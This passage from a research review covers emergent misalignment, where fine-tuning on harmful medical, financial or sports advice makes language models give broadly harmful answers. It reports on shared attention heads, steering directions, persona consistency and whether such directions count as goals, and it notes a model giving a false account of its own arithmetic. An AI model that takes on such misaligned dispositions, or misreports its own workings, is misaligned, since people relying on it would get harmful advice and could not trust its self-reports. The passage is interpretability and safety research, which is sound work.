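Removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning the narrow harmful behaviour in its training data, which may be the only reason it prevented the broad effect. Adding the subspace was enough to cause harmful answers, but this is less surprising because Nadaf had derived it from descriptions of a reckless speaker.

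In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) asked whether separately trained models also use the same components. They fine-tuned three versions of a three-billion-parameter model, one on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous sports recommendations. For each version, they ranked 368 attention heads by how far each moved the original model's activations towards the misaligned direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three versions. They then replaced the output of each version's top five heads with the original model's output.

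| Training data | Harmful answers before | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports recommendations | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable. Moving the heads' outputs from one version to another restored 59% to 119% of their original effect on the model's preference between fixed answers. Both experiments used only nine test prompts, although in the first the model generated 16 answers to each.

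A direction from an ordinary model can also reduce the harmful behaviour. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that Llama-3.3-70B gave harmful answers in 40.7% of cases after fine-tuning on risky financial advice. Steering with an honesty direction from the original model reduced this to 24.2% or 20.8%, depending on the method. The fine-tuned model therefore still responded to the original model's direction, but steering removed only about half of the harmful answers.

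### Evidence against one direction for all misbehaviour

The strongest evidence against a single misalignment direction comes from *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), which measured the similarity of misalignment directions on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. In Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the directions from training on medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, while those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04.

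They then removed directions from the model trained on medical advice. Removing its own direction lowered the rate of harmful answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.28%. If both directions simply measured how misaligned the model was, the second removal should have reduced the rate too.

The format of the training data seems to explain part of the difference. When Li and colleagues presented the same content as code to complete rather than as advice, it caused much less misbehaviour. All three of Haseeb and Tahir's datasets contain advice, so the heads common to all three may reflect that format. Their result doesn't show that a model trained on insecure code would use the same heads.

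Nadaf's findings may still be compatible with this, even though his shared subspace includes code. A subspace can have several dimensions, so it can contain two unrelated directions. One persona structure could then support different kinds of misbehaviour without any single direction controlling them all.

Li and colleagues also found that the harmful behaviour weakens as prompts get further from the training data. They used the model's activations before fine-tuning to measure this distance for 822 test prompts. Across 12 combinations of models and datasets, the average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73. They grouped up to 20 prompts together and reported results from the best layer, so predictions for individual prompts would probably be less accurate. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) likewise used activations recorded before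 fine-tuning to predict differences between questions.

These results fit a context-dependent disposition better than one that applies equally everywhere. Researchers can also estimate from a new prompt's activations how strongly the disposition will affect the model's response, which is a useful prediction that doesn't require a single goal.

The model's apparent persona also varies. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned a model on six kinds of harmful data. Some of the versions that behaved harmfully described themselves as misaligned, while others described themselves as aligned. This is evidence against a consistent persona, but only weak evidence about the mechanism, because a model's description of itself may not match its internal computation. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, gave a false account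 of how it added two numbers.

Even the size of the effect is uncertain. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to reverse the misbehaviour almost at once, but that differences in response length explained much of this result. It also found little evidence for a stable internal signature. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which measures eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, cites research in which the rate of misbehaviour changed substantially when different judges scored the same answers. Percentages from these studies are therefore better for comparing conditions within one experiment than models across studies.

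A direction that makes many answers harmful may also make a model sound like a reckless character in many contexts without making it compare actions by how much harm they would cause, so the direction isn't necessarily a goal. These studies mostly measure the content of separate answers. To show that a model has a goal, researchers would have to show that one internal objective leads it to choose different means in different situations because they serve the same end.

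### What arithmetic cannot show about goals

The arithmetic experiments mostly involve models with at most eight billion parameters producing single-token answers in one pass. An agent acts many times and can respond to the results of its earlier actions. With this feedback, simple rules can reliably produce an outcome. A thermostat that turns the heating on below 19 °C and off above 21 °C keeps a room near 20 °C in many kinds of weather without planning or searching. An agent that uses a bag of heuristics in each pass could therefore still look goal-directed over many steps. It may also keep its aim and plan in the text it writes, as a model can write out the steps of a long addition.

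A unified algorithm for addition isn't evidence of a goal, because a pocket calculator has such an algorithm but no goals. A sum also has only one correct answer, so researchers can't use addition to learn which of several outcomes a model would bring about if it could choose.

The chess and Sokoban networks are closer to agents, because they choose actions whose value depends on what happens later. They show that training can produce general procedures for working out consequences. But both play games with fixed rules and a clear definition of success. Jenner and colleagues caution that their results don't allow immediate conclusions about language models.
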